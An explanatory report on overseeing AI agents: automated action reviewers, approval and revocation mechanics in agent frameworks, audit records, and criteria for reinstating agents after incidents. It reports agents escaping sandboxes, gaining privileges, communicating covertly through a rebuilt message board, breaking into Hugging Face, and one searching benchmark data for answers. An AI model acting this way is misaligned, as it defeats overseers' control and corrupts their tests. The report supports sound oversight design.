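In Claude Code's auto mode, another AI model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. A quick first stage tends to block uncertain actions, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flagged. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person for a decision.

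On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the two stages together also missed more of the 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, 17% compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

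If these rates held for the invoice company, automated review would stop about eight of the 10 harmful payments and wrongly hold only four harmless ones. The queue would then be short enough for a person to spend 20 minutes on each held payment. However, nobody has shown that the rates carry over from programming to payments.

Having a person approve everything the automated reviewer lets through would add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of them. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. People can probably contribute more by examining what it blocks and a small random sample of what it lets through.

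Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. In Yan's results, by contrast, people who approved each action blocked about six points more overreach than the automated reviewer did, though the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

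*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that runs a command in an isolated environment, observes what changes, and restores the earlier state if the result is harmful. On one set of test tasks, harmful outcomes fell to 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. This approach suits an agent that edits files but wouldn't work for a bank transfer, since restoring the company's computer doesn't bring the money back.

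### The lack of long-term studies

None of these experiments followed reviewers for months in their own jobs, so habituation over a year and loss of skill remain largely unmeasured. Anthropic's usage data cover longer periods, but an approval rate doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

The evidence is also thinnest for the most powerful agents. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents that help run computer networks and IT systems. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations or make repairs.

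The experiments also concern single actions and finished pieces of work. None of them measured how well people decide whether to reinstate an agent, which is a different task. A finance manager, for example, might make that decision perhaps twice a year, after reading a report on a repair she can't check herself.

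## Does the agent system carry out the decision?

A reviewer's decision may not affect what the agent does next, even if it is careful and correct. The software must block any payment the finance manager rejects and make each payment she approves once, with the details she saw. A rejected payment that goes out anyway will appear on the bank statement. An approved payment that never goes out is easier to miss, because the dashboard lists it as approved and only the supplier is waiting for it.

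### Rejected work must stop and approved work must finish

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested both duties in three places where a decision can fail to take effect. The AI model has to choose the approved action. The framework, the software that runs the agent, has to pause the agent and resume it after an answer. The workflow has to send "approve" and "reject" down different paths. Deng and colleagues judged the results by what had changed in the test systems, not by the agent's own account.

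Three models each worked through 100 simulated retail cases, such as changing an address or cancelling an order, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They completed 293 of the 300 approved cases and carried out none of the 300 denied actions. In one failure, a model carried out one of two approved actions and asked again about the other. In another, it stopped to point out a price difference, which is arguably what it should do. Deng and colleagues picked cases because they were likely to cause trouble, so the 2.3% failure rate doesn't estimate how often models drop approved work in ordinary use. With only 100 rejections per model, seeing no denied actions carried out is still consistent with a model carrying out as many as 3.7% of them.

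CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, lost far more approved actions. It recorded each approval, but after certain pauses in workflows with parallel or branching steps, it didn't reschedule the approved step. As a result, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened, although the software still had the approval and all the business data. None of the 672 rejected actions were carried out. When the researchers repaired the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions went through. The 50% figure depends heavily on the choice of tests, which triggered the same fault repeatedly by running 42 retail cases through many configurations, so it doesn't represent the share of approvals that CrewAI's users lose.

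Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower fault. When a person approved two cancellations and both approvals came back in one reply, only one cancellation went ahead, in all three tasks and with all three models. When the approvals came back in separate replies, both cancellations went ahead. If the finance manager approves a day's 60 payments in one list, the company should therefore count how many went out.

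For the workflow test, Deng and colleagues took 100 public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting applications, and replaced the outside services with stand-ins. They could fairly compare approval with rejection in 59 workflows. Four of these (6.8%) carried out the protected action after the person had pressed "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer, and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video and publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path but wrote the status "Approved" at the end. The sample favoured workflows whose approval step was easy to interpret, so the rate among all n8n workflows could be quite different.

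All four faulty workflows contained an approval step, so an auditor who only looked for one would have passed them. A better test is to reject a harmless case and check that the system doesn't act, then approve the same case and check that it does.

### Actions that run during a pause

An agent that is waiting for approval of one action can still carry out another, although people who ask it to wait usually assume that the whole agent waits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that involved no AI model. Five could request approval before an action, and in all five, another action in the same step went ahead while the framework was waiting for the answer.

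Suppose the invoice agent asks for approval to pay a supplier and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The finance manager rejects the payment, but the email has already gone. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five frameworks, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran while the workflow was paused for approval. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 scheduled for later steps.

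How often this happens depends on whether the model proposes both actions together. With real models in control, Khan recorded the fault in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. LangGraph also restarts an interrupted step from its beginning, so after the approval it would repeat a payment that the agent had made earlier in that step. The oversight itself would then cause another duplicate for the invoice company.

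Khan's remedy is to make every action pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't control an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

### One payment from display to execution

Suppose the machine-parts supplier has confirmed its new bank account, and the finance manager opens the €31,200 case at 14:00 on Friday. A carefully designed system would handle her approval as follows.

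1. The dashboard displays the stored request: the amount, the currency, the invoice number and the full account number. It also computes a hash of these details, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes.
2. She approves at 14:06, after a fresh identity check. The approval service stores her decision with the hash and makes it valid for one payment until 14:16.
3. The agent asks the payment service to pay. The payment service computes the hash of the request it has received and compares it with the one she approved.
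4. The service checks that the approval hasn't expired, that nobody has used or withdrawn it, that she is still an approver and that the invoice is still unpaid.
5. In one indivisible database operation, the service repeats these checks, marks the approval as used and writes the payment order. Nobody can withdraw the approval between the last check and the order.
6. The service sends the order to the bank with a unique reference. If the connection fails, it sends the same reference again, and the bank recognises the repeat. Without such a reference, the invoice agent's retry at 10:15 produced a second payment.

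Step 6 works only if the bank supports such references, usually called idempotency keys. Otherwise the service has to check with the bank whether the last attempt went through before it tries again.

The payment service must also be the only software that holds the bank credential. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that before agents, the person who approved a change to a program usually held the credential for making it, so the same person approved the change and made it. Now an agent may hold that credential while the person reads the case somewhere else. The agent can then act without the approval and skip all six steps. The paper also notes that a log entry such as "Alice approved" is useless for step 3 because it doesn't identify what she approved or under which rules.

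### Single-use approvals in an electricity control room

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype assistant that uses approvals of this kind. It helps control-room staff analyse a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. If the assistant proposes an action with side effects, the software creates an approval token, a credential that permits one use of one tool. The software ties the token to the user, the session, the tool and the exact arguments, and by default the token expires after 300 seconds. If two requests use the same token at the same moment, only one succeeds.

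The software records the use of the token and the completion of the action as separate events. If an engineer finds a record that the token was used but none that the action was completed, the engineer knows that somebody approved an action that may not have finished. Deng and colleagues found this kind of loss in CrewAI.

In 1,416 test runs with four AI models behind a protective layer, no action with side effects went ahead without approval. Without the layer, one of the same models acted without approval in all 45 runs that called for approval. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. However, only 12 of the benchmark's 118 tasks were ordinary approval cases, so the evidence for the approval rule comes from far fewer than 1,416 runs. The actions that needed approval were also fairly mild: simulating the loss of a power line and starting two kinds of forecast.

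A token tied to exact arguments prevents the agent from changing the account number after the finance manager approves. It doesn't by itself protect against changes outside those arguments. If the supplier phones at 14:08 to report that someone has broken into its email, the arguments still match and the token is still valid.

### Rechecking authority at the moment of action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls the solution commit-time authorisation. The service that makes a change permanent has to establish, in the same indivisible operation, that a complete and current justification covers it. For the parts supplier's payment, this means that:

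- a live approval covers this exact payment;
- the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the confirmed bank account;
- any step that had to come first is complete, such as a second approval;
- the request matches what the approver saw;
- the agent or process that sent the request still has permission to act.

A single approval has to satisfy all these conditions. Suppose the finance manager approves the invoice on Monday, the supplier's bank details change on Tuesday, and the treasurer approves the payment with the new details on Wednesday but then withdraws that approval. Software that checks each condition separately would find one approval that has not been withdrawn (Monday's) and one based on the current details (Wednesday's). It would make the payment even though the only approval for the new account had been withdrawn.

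These failures occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the product carried out an action that the approval didn't cover, for instance because the screen left out part of the command. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something important changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so they can't be used to compare products or estimate a failure rate.

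Deng and colleagues found similar behaviour in Agno, another agent framework. In four tests, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but Agno made the transfer every time. In four more tests, the user sent a message cancelling one transfer and approving another, but Agno made the cancelled transfer before it processed the message.

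Telling the agent about a change helps but isn't enough. In 36 tasks, an owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact midway. GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised write in 25 of them when nobody told it about the change, and in one when it received a notice. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, still made unauthorised writes in 15 tasks with the notice, mostly because it had requested the write before the notice could arrive. In a separate test with LangChain's approval feature, the change came after the model had requested the write, so the model could not react. All 28 writes went through without valid authority. When the software checked authority at the moment of action, it refused all 28.

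On average, the check took less than a millisecond of an operation that lasted about 50. Needless refusals are a bigger problem. If the company ties an approval to the supplier's whole record, correcting a phone number will invalidate the approval. If the finance manager approves two changes to the same record together, making the first can invalidate the approval for the second. Tying the approval only to the facts that matter, such as the account number, avoids most of these refusals, but somebody has to decide which facts those are. The software can't protect against changes to a fact the company forgot to list.

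If approvals and payments are in separate services, no single database operation can cover both. The approval service can then issue a short-lived reservation for the exact payment, which the payment service uses up when it writes the order. If the finance manager withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go ahead until the reservation expires. With a lifetime of τ and clocks that are each within ε of the true time, the reservation expires at most τ + 2ε after it is issued. A 300-second reservation with clocks accurate to one second could therefore last 302 seconds.

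The reservation's lifetime can usually be much shorter. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on two cloud machines, 96.75% of requests that didn't compete for the same record finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and all of them finished within 300 milliseconds. The reservation doesn't have to cover the minutes the finance manager spends reading a case, because the software needs it only after she has decided.

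### Why a disabled agent may still act

Suppose the invoice agent schedules a bank payment for noon and asks the purchasing agent to pay a deposit, and two minutes later the monitor suspends the invoice agent. Blocking the invoice agent's access stops neither payment, because the bank has already accepted the scheduled payment and the purchasing agent can pay the deposit with its own access.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine the signs that people commonly take as proof of a stop.

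| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Queued payments and tasks that the agent gave to others |
| The agent's program has ended | That one program is no longer running | Timers, scheduled jobs and work on other machines |
| The agent's token no longer works | Services that check this token will refuse it | Other tokens derived from it, and jobs that a service has already accepted |
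| One service has no unfinished work | That service was clear when it checked | Messages on their way from another service |

Ordinary stop controls are often weaker than their names suggest. In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one arrangement in which an action took effect after the software had reported a cancellation. *Airlock* (2026) lists the controls that several frameworks offer, and CrewAI had limits on time and repetitions but no command to stop or cancel. Under A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, an agent attempts a cancellation "but success is not guaranteed".

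Stopping an agent should also withdraw any approval requests that are still open. Otherwise, a person can stop the agent, then press "Allow" on a request still on the screen, and the step runs, as Joshi (2026) describes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. The stop should reach any helper agents that the agent has started as well. Joshi's own software failed the stop item on the checklist that the paper proposes.

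### What a complete stop must establish

Zhu and Wang set a stricter standard. For the invoice agent, the company would have to establish that:

1. nobody can create new tokens, tasks or permissions from the authority it has suspended;
2. every service that can carry out an action now refuses requests that rely on that authority, including requests with older tokens;
3. every existing job, timer, token and delegated task has finished, ended or moved to a separate permission that is still valid;
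4. every message between services has an explanation, so that a job can't be in transit while both sides look idle.

The purchasing agent makes the third condition hard to meet. It also works for the purchasing department, so shutting it down would stop legitimate orders, but if it keeps running, it may pay the deposit for the suspended agent. Under Zhu and Wang's design, it can continue a task only if someone else's current permission covers that task without the suspended authority. The agent would therefore place the purchasing department's orders but not pay the deposit.

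Their system reports that the authority has stopped, that it hasn't, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. It never counts a service as stopped if the service fails to reply within the time limit. This rule is sensible for dashboards, but many have only the labels "active" and "suspended". If the label were "Suspended, bank not yet confirmed", the finance team would know to phone the bank before noon.

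Zhu and Wang ran 17 test scenarios, and all of them ended as expected. An action the agent had already scheduled still took effect when the software only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source. The action failed when the receiving service also refused requests under the old authority. None of the tests involved a real outside provider. If a bank offered no way to query or block a scheduled payment, the result would be uncertain however well the company had designed its own systems.

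### What an approval record should contain

An approval record lets the payment service check a decision before acting on it and an investigator understand the decision later. The record for the parts supplier's payment might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | User 24400320 at the company's identity provider, with her name |
| Role | Payment approver, under version 12 of the permission table |
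| Time | Friday 14:06; signed in with a security key at 14:05 |
| Evidence shown | Version 4 of the case page, including the invoice, the order and a note of the phone call |
| Exact scope | One payment of €31,200 for invoice 7741 to the account ending 3386, before 14:16 |
| Meaning of the signature | "I have checked the payee and the amount, and I approve this payment" |
| Reason | "Supplier confirmed the new account by phone at 13:40, on the number in our own files" |
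| Observed effect | The bank accepted one payment at 14:07; Monday's statement shows one debit |

The entry for the observed effect should come from the bank, not from the agent. Until that entry is filled in, the approval counts as unfinished. A daily search for empty entries would catch approved payments that the software had lost. For a reinstatement, the scope would list the restored permissions, their limits and any end date, and the observed effect would list what the agent can actually do.

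Bindschaedler and colleagues' design stores much of this in a ledger to which the software can only add entries. When the system reuses an earlier decision for an identical request, or approves a request automatically under a rule, it adds a record identifying that decision or rule. The researchers rebuilt such records from public data, including 236,532 translated passages. One rule let short, apparently low-risk passages skip review, but in about 63% of those cases the recorded human decision was different. They could trace the problem to the rule because the records identified it. They haven't tested the design in a working approval system, and they acknowledge that a valid record doesn't make the decision correct.

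For comparison, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), Part 11 of Title 21, sets rules for electronic records required by the US Food and Drug Administration. Under section 11.50, a signed record and any version of it that people read must include the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Section 11.70 requires a link between the signature and its record, so that nobody can move the signature to another record by ordinary means.

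Part 11 doesn't apply to the invoice company, but its requirement that a signature state its meaning is worth copying. If the reviewer and the finance manager both press a button labelled "OK", an investigator can't tell whether the reviewer approved the payment or only confirmed having read the case. Part 11 also simplifies signing many records in a row. Without biometrics, the first signature in a continuous session needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password, and each later signature needs at least one component that only the signer can use. This would suit a finance manager with ten payments to approve, but a reinstatement should require at least two components even in the middle of a session.

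Section 11.50 doesn't require a reason, the evidence shown to the signer or the effect. That is understandable for a laboratory report, because the report already contains what the signer is vouching for. But when the finance manager approves an agent's action, she signs before the action happens, so the record has to include what she knew beforehand and what happened afterwards.

### Tamper resistance and privacy

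Part 11 requires secure, time-stamped audit trails in which changes do not obscure earlier entries. If the finance manager typed the wrong reason, she should add a correction and leave the original in place. The agent should not have permission to write to the ledger, and no approver or administrator should be able to alter past entries.

Software can make changes to the log easier to detect by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone later alters an approval, it will no longer match the hash in the next entry. An administrator with full control could still recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control, such as its auditor. The hashes protect entries only after the system has written them, so they won't reveal that the dashboard recorded the wrong account number in the first place.

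The evidence can also be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that their records can't show what the reviewer saw or heard outside the stored case. For example, the phone call to the supplier is in the record only because somebody wrote it down.

A complete record contains a lot of personal information. The invoice may include a sole trader's home address and bank account, and the approval times show how quickly each employee works. The company may later have to delete some of this information, which it can't do from a permanent ledger. It can instead keep the invoices and case pages in a separate store with tighter access and a fixed retention period, and put only their hashes in the ledger. The hashes should include a secret random value, because otherwise anyone could test possible account numbers until one matched. Once the company deletes the invoice and case page, the ledger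 will still show who approved the payment and when, but nobody will be able to reconstruct what the approver saw.

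## What should be checked before an agent is reinstated?

At 15:30 the finance manager has a report on the duplicate payment, a short description of the new retry step and a reminder about nine urgent invoices. That isn't enough to reinstate the invoice agent. The table lists what she should have before she decides.

| Check | What she needs for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Cause | An explanation of the duplicate that fits both the agent's log and the bank statement |
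| Stop | Confirmation from the bank that no scheduled payment from the agent is still waiting |
| Evidence | Saved copies of the logs, the settings and the version of the agent that failed |
| Repair | The change to the retry step, and a second safeguard that doesn't depend on it |
| Memory and credentials | The agent's notes on unfinished payments, and a new credential for the bank |
| Replay | Results from the same situation for the old and the repaired version |
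| Limited access | The permissions to restore first, with a payment limit and an end date |
| Another stop | The events that will suspend the agent again, and who is on duty |

Some of this work can happen in parallel. Staff should confirm the stop and save the evidence while the reviewer is still looking for the cause, because both get harder with time. But the engineer can't choose the right repair before knowing the cause, or replay the incident before making the repair.

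### Finding the cause and keeping the evidence

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a restart that came too early. By 4 July, heavy use by the company's agents had brought down an internal service for installing software packages. Security staff blocked one route agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and rebuilt a message board for exchanging information. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

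The staff had fixed real weaknesses, but the people leading the response didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate with each other. Another team had seen signs of this, and of forbidden internet access, in late May. An approver should therefore ask whether anyone else has seen the agent misbehave. At the invoice company, for example, an accounts clerk might have noticed a duplicate payment in May, got the money back from the supplier and never mentioned it.

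Rebuilding the service also cleared the message board before those leaders understood its importance. A repair can easily destroy evidence this way, so someone should first copy the agent's logs, instructions, settings and memory, and the replies it received from other systems. Eide and Holt would keep raw logs permanently, separate from the record of a robot's current permissions, which people revise after each review. If the invoice company kept only the current permissions, a later investigator couldn't tell what the agent was allowed to do on the day it paid twice.

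The failed version is evidence too. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the research model mainly responsible. For the invoice agent, it's enough to keep a copy of the old retry step and a note of which model it was using.

An investigator can also misread the evidence. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found in September that some assessments of its alerts had been too optimistic. In those assessments, an agent's failure to obtain the information it was looking for was taken as a sign that its attempt to reach an outside service had failed, even though its requests had gone out. The invoice agent made much the same mistake at 10:15, when it took a missing confirmation to mean that the bank hadn't paid.

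### Confirming that the agent stopped

The September case began on the 20th, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. A monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes later and a person responded quickly, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* reports that there was confusion about whether to stop the run.

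If an agent keeps acting after someone presses "Suspend", investigators have to account for everything it did in that time, and the stop mechanism also needs repair before a restart. The approver should therefore ask when the agent took its last action, as recorded by the services it used, because this may be much later than the time someone pressed "Suspend".

For the invoice agent, the bank's records should show no payment request after the monitor blocked its access at 10:21. If they show one at 10:40, something else still has a working credential or is acting on the agent's behalf, and the finance manager should refuse to reinstate the agent until somebody finds the source. Zhu and Wang's conditions for a complete stop are a useful checklist.

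### Repairing the fault, the memory and the credentials

Mediafax reports that after the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which would have prevented the access. The invoice company can likewise back up the repaired retry step with a unique reference for each payment, so that the bank should still catch a duplicate if the engineer has overlooked a case.

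The two safeguards have to be independent, though. If the agent created a new reference for each attempt, the bank would treat the retry as a new payment. The software should therefore create one reference per invoice and store it where the agent can't change it.

The same fault may also have happened before without anyone noticing. OpenAI's review found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, and its monitor had rated some of them less severely than it should have. The invoice company should search its past payments for duplicates and check whether its other agents use the same retry step.

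An agent's memory can carry a fault through a restart. The invoice agent may have stored a note that the 10:14 payment failed, and the repaired version could act on it. The 41 invoices on its work list need checking against the bank statement for the same reason. It's better to save a copy of the memory and correct the wrong entries than to delete everything. Deletion would be simpler, but the agent would also lose its correct notes about which invoices it had paid.

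Agents may also keep notes outside their official memory. The unauthorised exchanges that OpenAI investigated often began when an agent left a file in an outside system as a reminder to itself, and other agents then found it. Whoever inspects the invoice agent should look through the shared folders and comment fields it can write to.

The company should replace every credential the agent could read, including those it apparently never used. New credentials won't be enough if the agent can obtain them again. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials when it rebuilt the package service in July, and agents found another way to the internet the same day.

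### Replaying the incident

In a replay, engineers put the repaired agent back in the situation in which it failed. For the invoice agent, they can build a stand-in for the bank that accepts a payment and then drops the connection before confirming it. They should run the old version first. If it doesn't send a duplicate payment, the replay has left out something important, and a clean result from the new version is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

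OpenAI used replays before it restored the long-running model it had paused earlier in 2026. That model had repeatedly worked around its limits. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the chat service Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

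OpenAI added a monitor and tests based on these failures, and trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

That judgement seems generous in at least one case, where the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. An approver should rate a miss like this by what the command would have done. OpenAI also gives no counts, so an outside reader can't tell whether the safeguards missed one unwanted action in 50 or one in five.

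OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay won't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because models behave partly at random and engineers can't reconstruct the surroundings perfectly. If the old version repeats its mistake in only 30% of replays, a repair that did nothing would still leave a 70% chance of the agent behaving correctly in one replay, and about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of it doing so in nine in a row. Engineers can do this calculation only if they have measured how often the old version fails.

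Hindsight can make the results of a replay look too good. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But its researchers had already improved the monitoring for the kinds of behaviour seen in that incident, so the estimate is probably too favourable. To reduce this bias, the invoice company could have someone other than the engineer prepare some of the test cases and withhold them until the repair is finished.

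Eide and Holt would require the retest to include every confirmed failure. Otherwise a robot could regain its authority by doing well on new scenarios that don't test for the old fault. An agent can also pass a replay of one incident and fail on a slightly different one, so the approver needs results from both kinds of test.

### How many clean replays are enough?

The answer depends on what a failure costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent saves €5 per invoice after its running costs, and that a duplicate payment costs €500 on average after the company has recovered what it can. If p is the probability that an invoice leads to a duplicate, the agent is worth running when:

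500p < 5, or p < 1%

No test can prove that the rate is below 1%, but enough clean results make a higher rate hard to believe. If the true rate were exactly 1% and the replays were independent, the probability of n clean replays in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. At 299 replays it drops just below 5%:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If the agent makes no mistakes in 299 independent, representative replays, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that fails on 1% or more of invoices would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Ten replays without a mistake would give an upper bound of 26%, and 60, a normal day's work for the agent, would give about 5%.

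A good agent can also easily fail this test. One that fails on only 0.2% of invoices has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 replays. The company could allow one failure and still reach an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but it would need 473 replays, and somebody should find the cause of the failure anyway. Once the engineer changes the agent, the count has to start again. If the company repeats the test after each unsuccessful repair, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

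Replays often aren't independent. Suppose the engineer has records of 13 incidents and replays each one 23 times, for a total of 299 replays. If every replay of the same incident ends the same way, the company has only 13 independent results, and the upper bound is about 21%.

The test invoices may not be representative. If the bank's confirmation goes missing once in 1,000 payments, there is a 74% chance that 299 ordinary invoices won't include a single case, and the old agent would pass with its fault intact. The engineer can test the repair much better by forcing a missing confirmation in every replay, but those replays don't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary work. The company therefore needs both the forced failures and a separate set of ordinary invoices to estimate that rate.

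An agent may also recognise a test. When the agent in OpenAI's September incident got stuck, it guessed that its task came from a public benchmark and searched the benchmark's data for the answer, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its replays will not reliably show how it behaves in ordinary work.

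Even a perfect test result can go out of date. Eide and Holt point out that a robot's certification can stop applying when its surroundings change, even if the robot doesn't. The invoice agent's results would be of doubtful value after the bank introduced a new payment interface or the company bought a competitor with 400 unfamiliar suppliers.

One weakness of the break-even rate is that it relies on an average loss. A single unrecovered duplicate payment of €25,000 would cancel the savings on 5,000 invoices, or nearly 17 weeks of work. Lowering the payment limit would reduce this risk immediately, whereas running more replays would do little.

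### Restoring access in stages

Eide and Holt propose four stages for returning a robot to work:

1. In shadow mode, the robot carries out its plans, but a person confirms every consequential action before it takes effect.
2. In a supervised trial, it works under full human oversight for a set period and on a set range of tasks.
3. Before it regains its authority, a formal audit examines its record, the cause of the incident and the repair.
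4. If people revoked its authority instead of suspending it, it must also pass the full certification again.

Nobody has shown that robots or software agents fail less often after following this proposal. But Eide and Holt argue persuasively that there should be some route to reinstatement, because if every suspension were permanent, operators would have an incentive to hide faults instead of correcting them.

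The order of the stages is open to question. The audit comes after the robot has started working again, which gives the auditors fresh evidence but relies on supervisors to catch anything that goes wrong in the meantime. OpenAI's agents in July were doing things that the people in charge of the response didn't know about. If an agent can act without its supervisors knowing, the company should find the cause before the first stage begins. The invoice agent is a simpler case because it can pay only through one service, so starting it in shadow mode the same afternoon seems reasonable.

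For the first week, the finance team would approve each of the agent's payments. There would be about 300, roughly as many as in the replay test, and they would be for real invoices. They still wouldn't be fully independent, since one bank outage could affect dozens of them. The week also may not include the end of a month. The team should count every duplicate the agent proposes, including those that people catch. It should also compare the payments with the bank statement, because tired approvers may let a duplicate through.

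In the second week, the agent could pay known suppliers up to €5,000 without approval. The finance manager should decide in advance what it must achieve before the limit rises. Otherwise the next stage may start because people are fed up with approving payments.

### OpenAI's restarts in 2026

OpenAI restored paused work on three occasions in 2026.

| | Long-running model | After the Hugging Face break-in | October restart |
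|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model worked around its limits during internal use | Agents broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face | An agent in training reached a public chatbot |
| Checks | New tests, a new monitor and replays | An individual review of each workload against stricter security rules | AI agents tried to break out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found |
| Remaining failures | Missed actions, all rated low-severity | In August, many workloads still fell short of the new rules | OpenAI ruled out only easy, hidden routes to the internet |
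| Restored scope | Limited internal access | Some workloads, with new restrictions | Training and internal use, without live internet access |
| Named approver | None | None | None in press accounts |

The long-running model was back in limited use several weeks before OpenAI described the case on 20 July. That day, investigators connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had invested in monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but those monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to the break-in. An approver should therefore check whether a new safeguard works and where it applies.

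After the break-in, OpenAI paused runs of its most advanced models in research systems if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided case by case whether other workloads could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra, its next major model, were still on hold. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the more secure systems.

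It makes sense to restore safety work first, because engineers need some of it to test the repairs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that most of the computing resources used for training experiments with Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August went to testing security and safety improvements.

A partial pause can shift work elsewhere, so a company that suspends one agent should check where its work has gone. According to the same post, OpenAI imposed extra restrictions on Astra on 7 August, and over the following week the computing resources for Astra-class training fell by 59.2%. Those for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of training in the analysis hardly changed. Similarly, if staff give the nine urgent invoices to the purchasing agent and it uses the same retry step, the invoices are still exposed to the same fault.

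News reports give different dates for the September incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's report, according to Rediff, gives 20 September. The later date also fits OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune, that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's date is probably a typing error.

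The 11 days are counted from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected training run. It later decided to pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and announced this on 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted as little as six days.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected to the outside for measurements, logs and sign-ins, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then installed software patches and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a difficult route or one that the monitors would notice.

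OpenAI has deliberately restored only narrow access to its agents in training, which now practise on stored copies of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI will keep this limit until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained what improvements that would take. ynet reports that Anthropic had already ended live internet access in all its internal tests after its models exploited weaknesses in websites and got around access limits.

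OpenAI said it wouldn't resume training the model in the September incident, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Mediafax reports that OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. In Eide and Holt's terms, OpenAI's decision is closer to revocation than to suspension.

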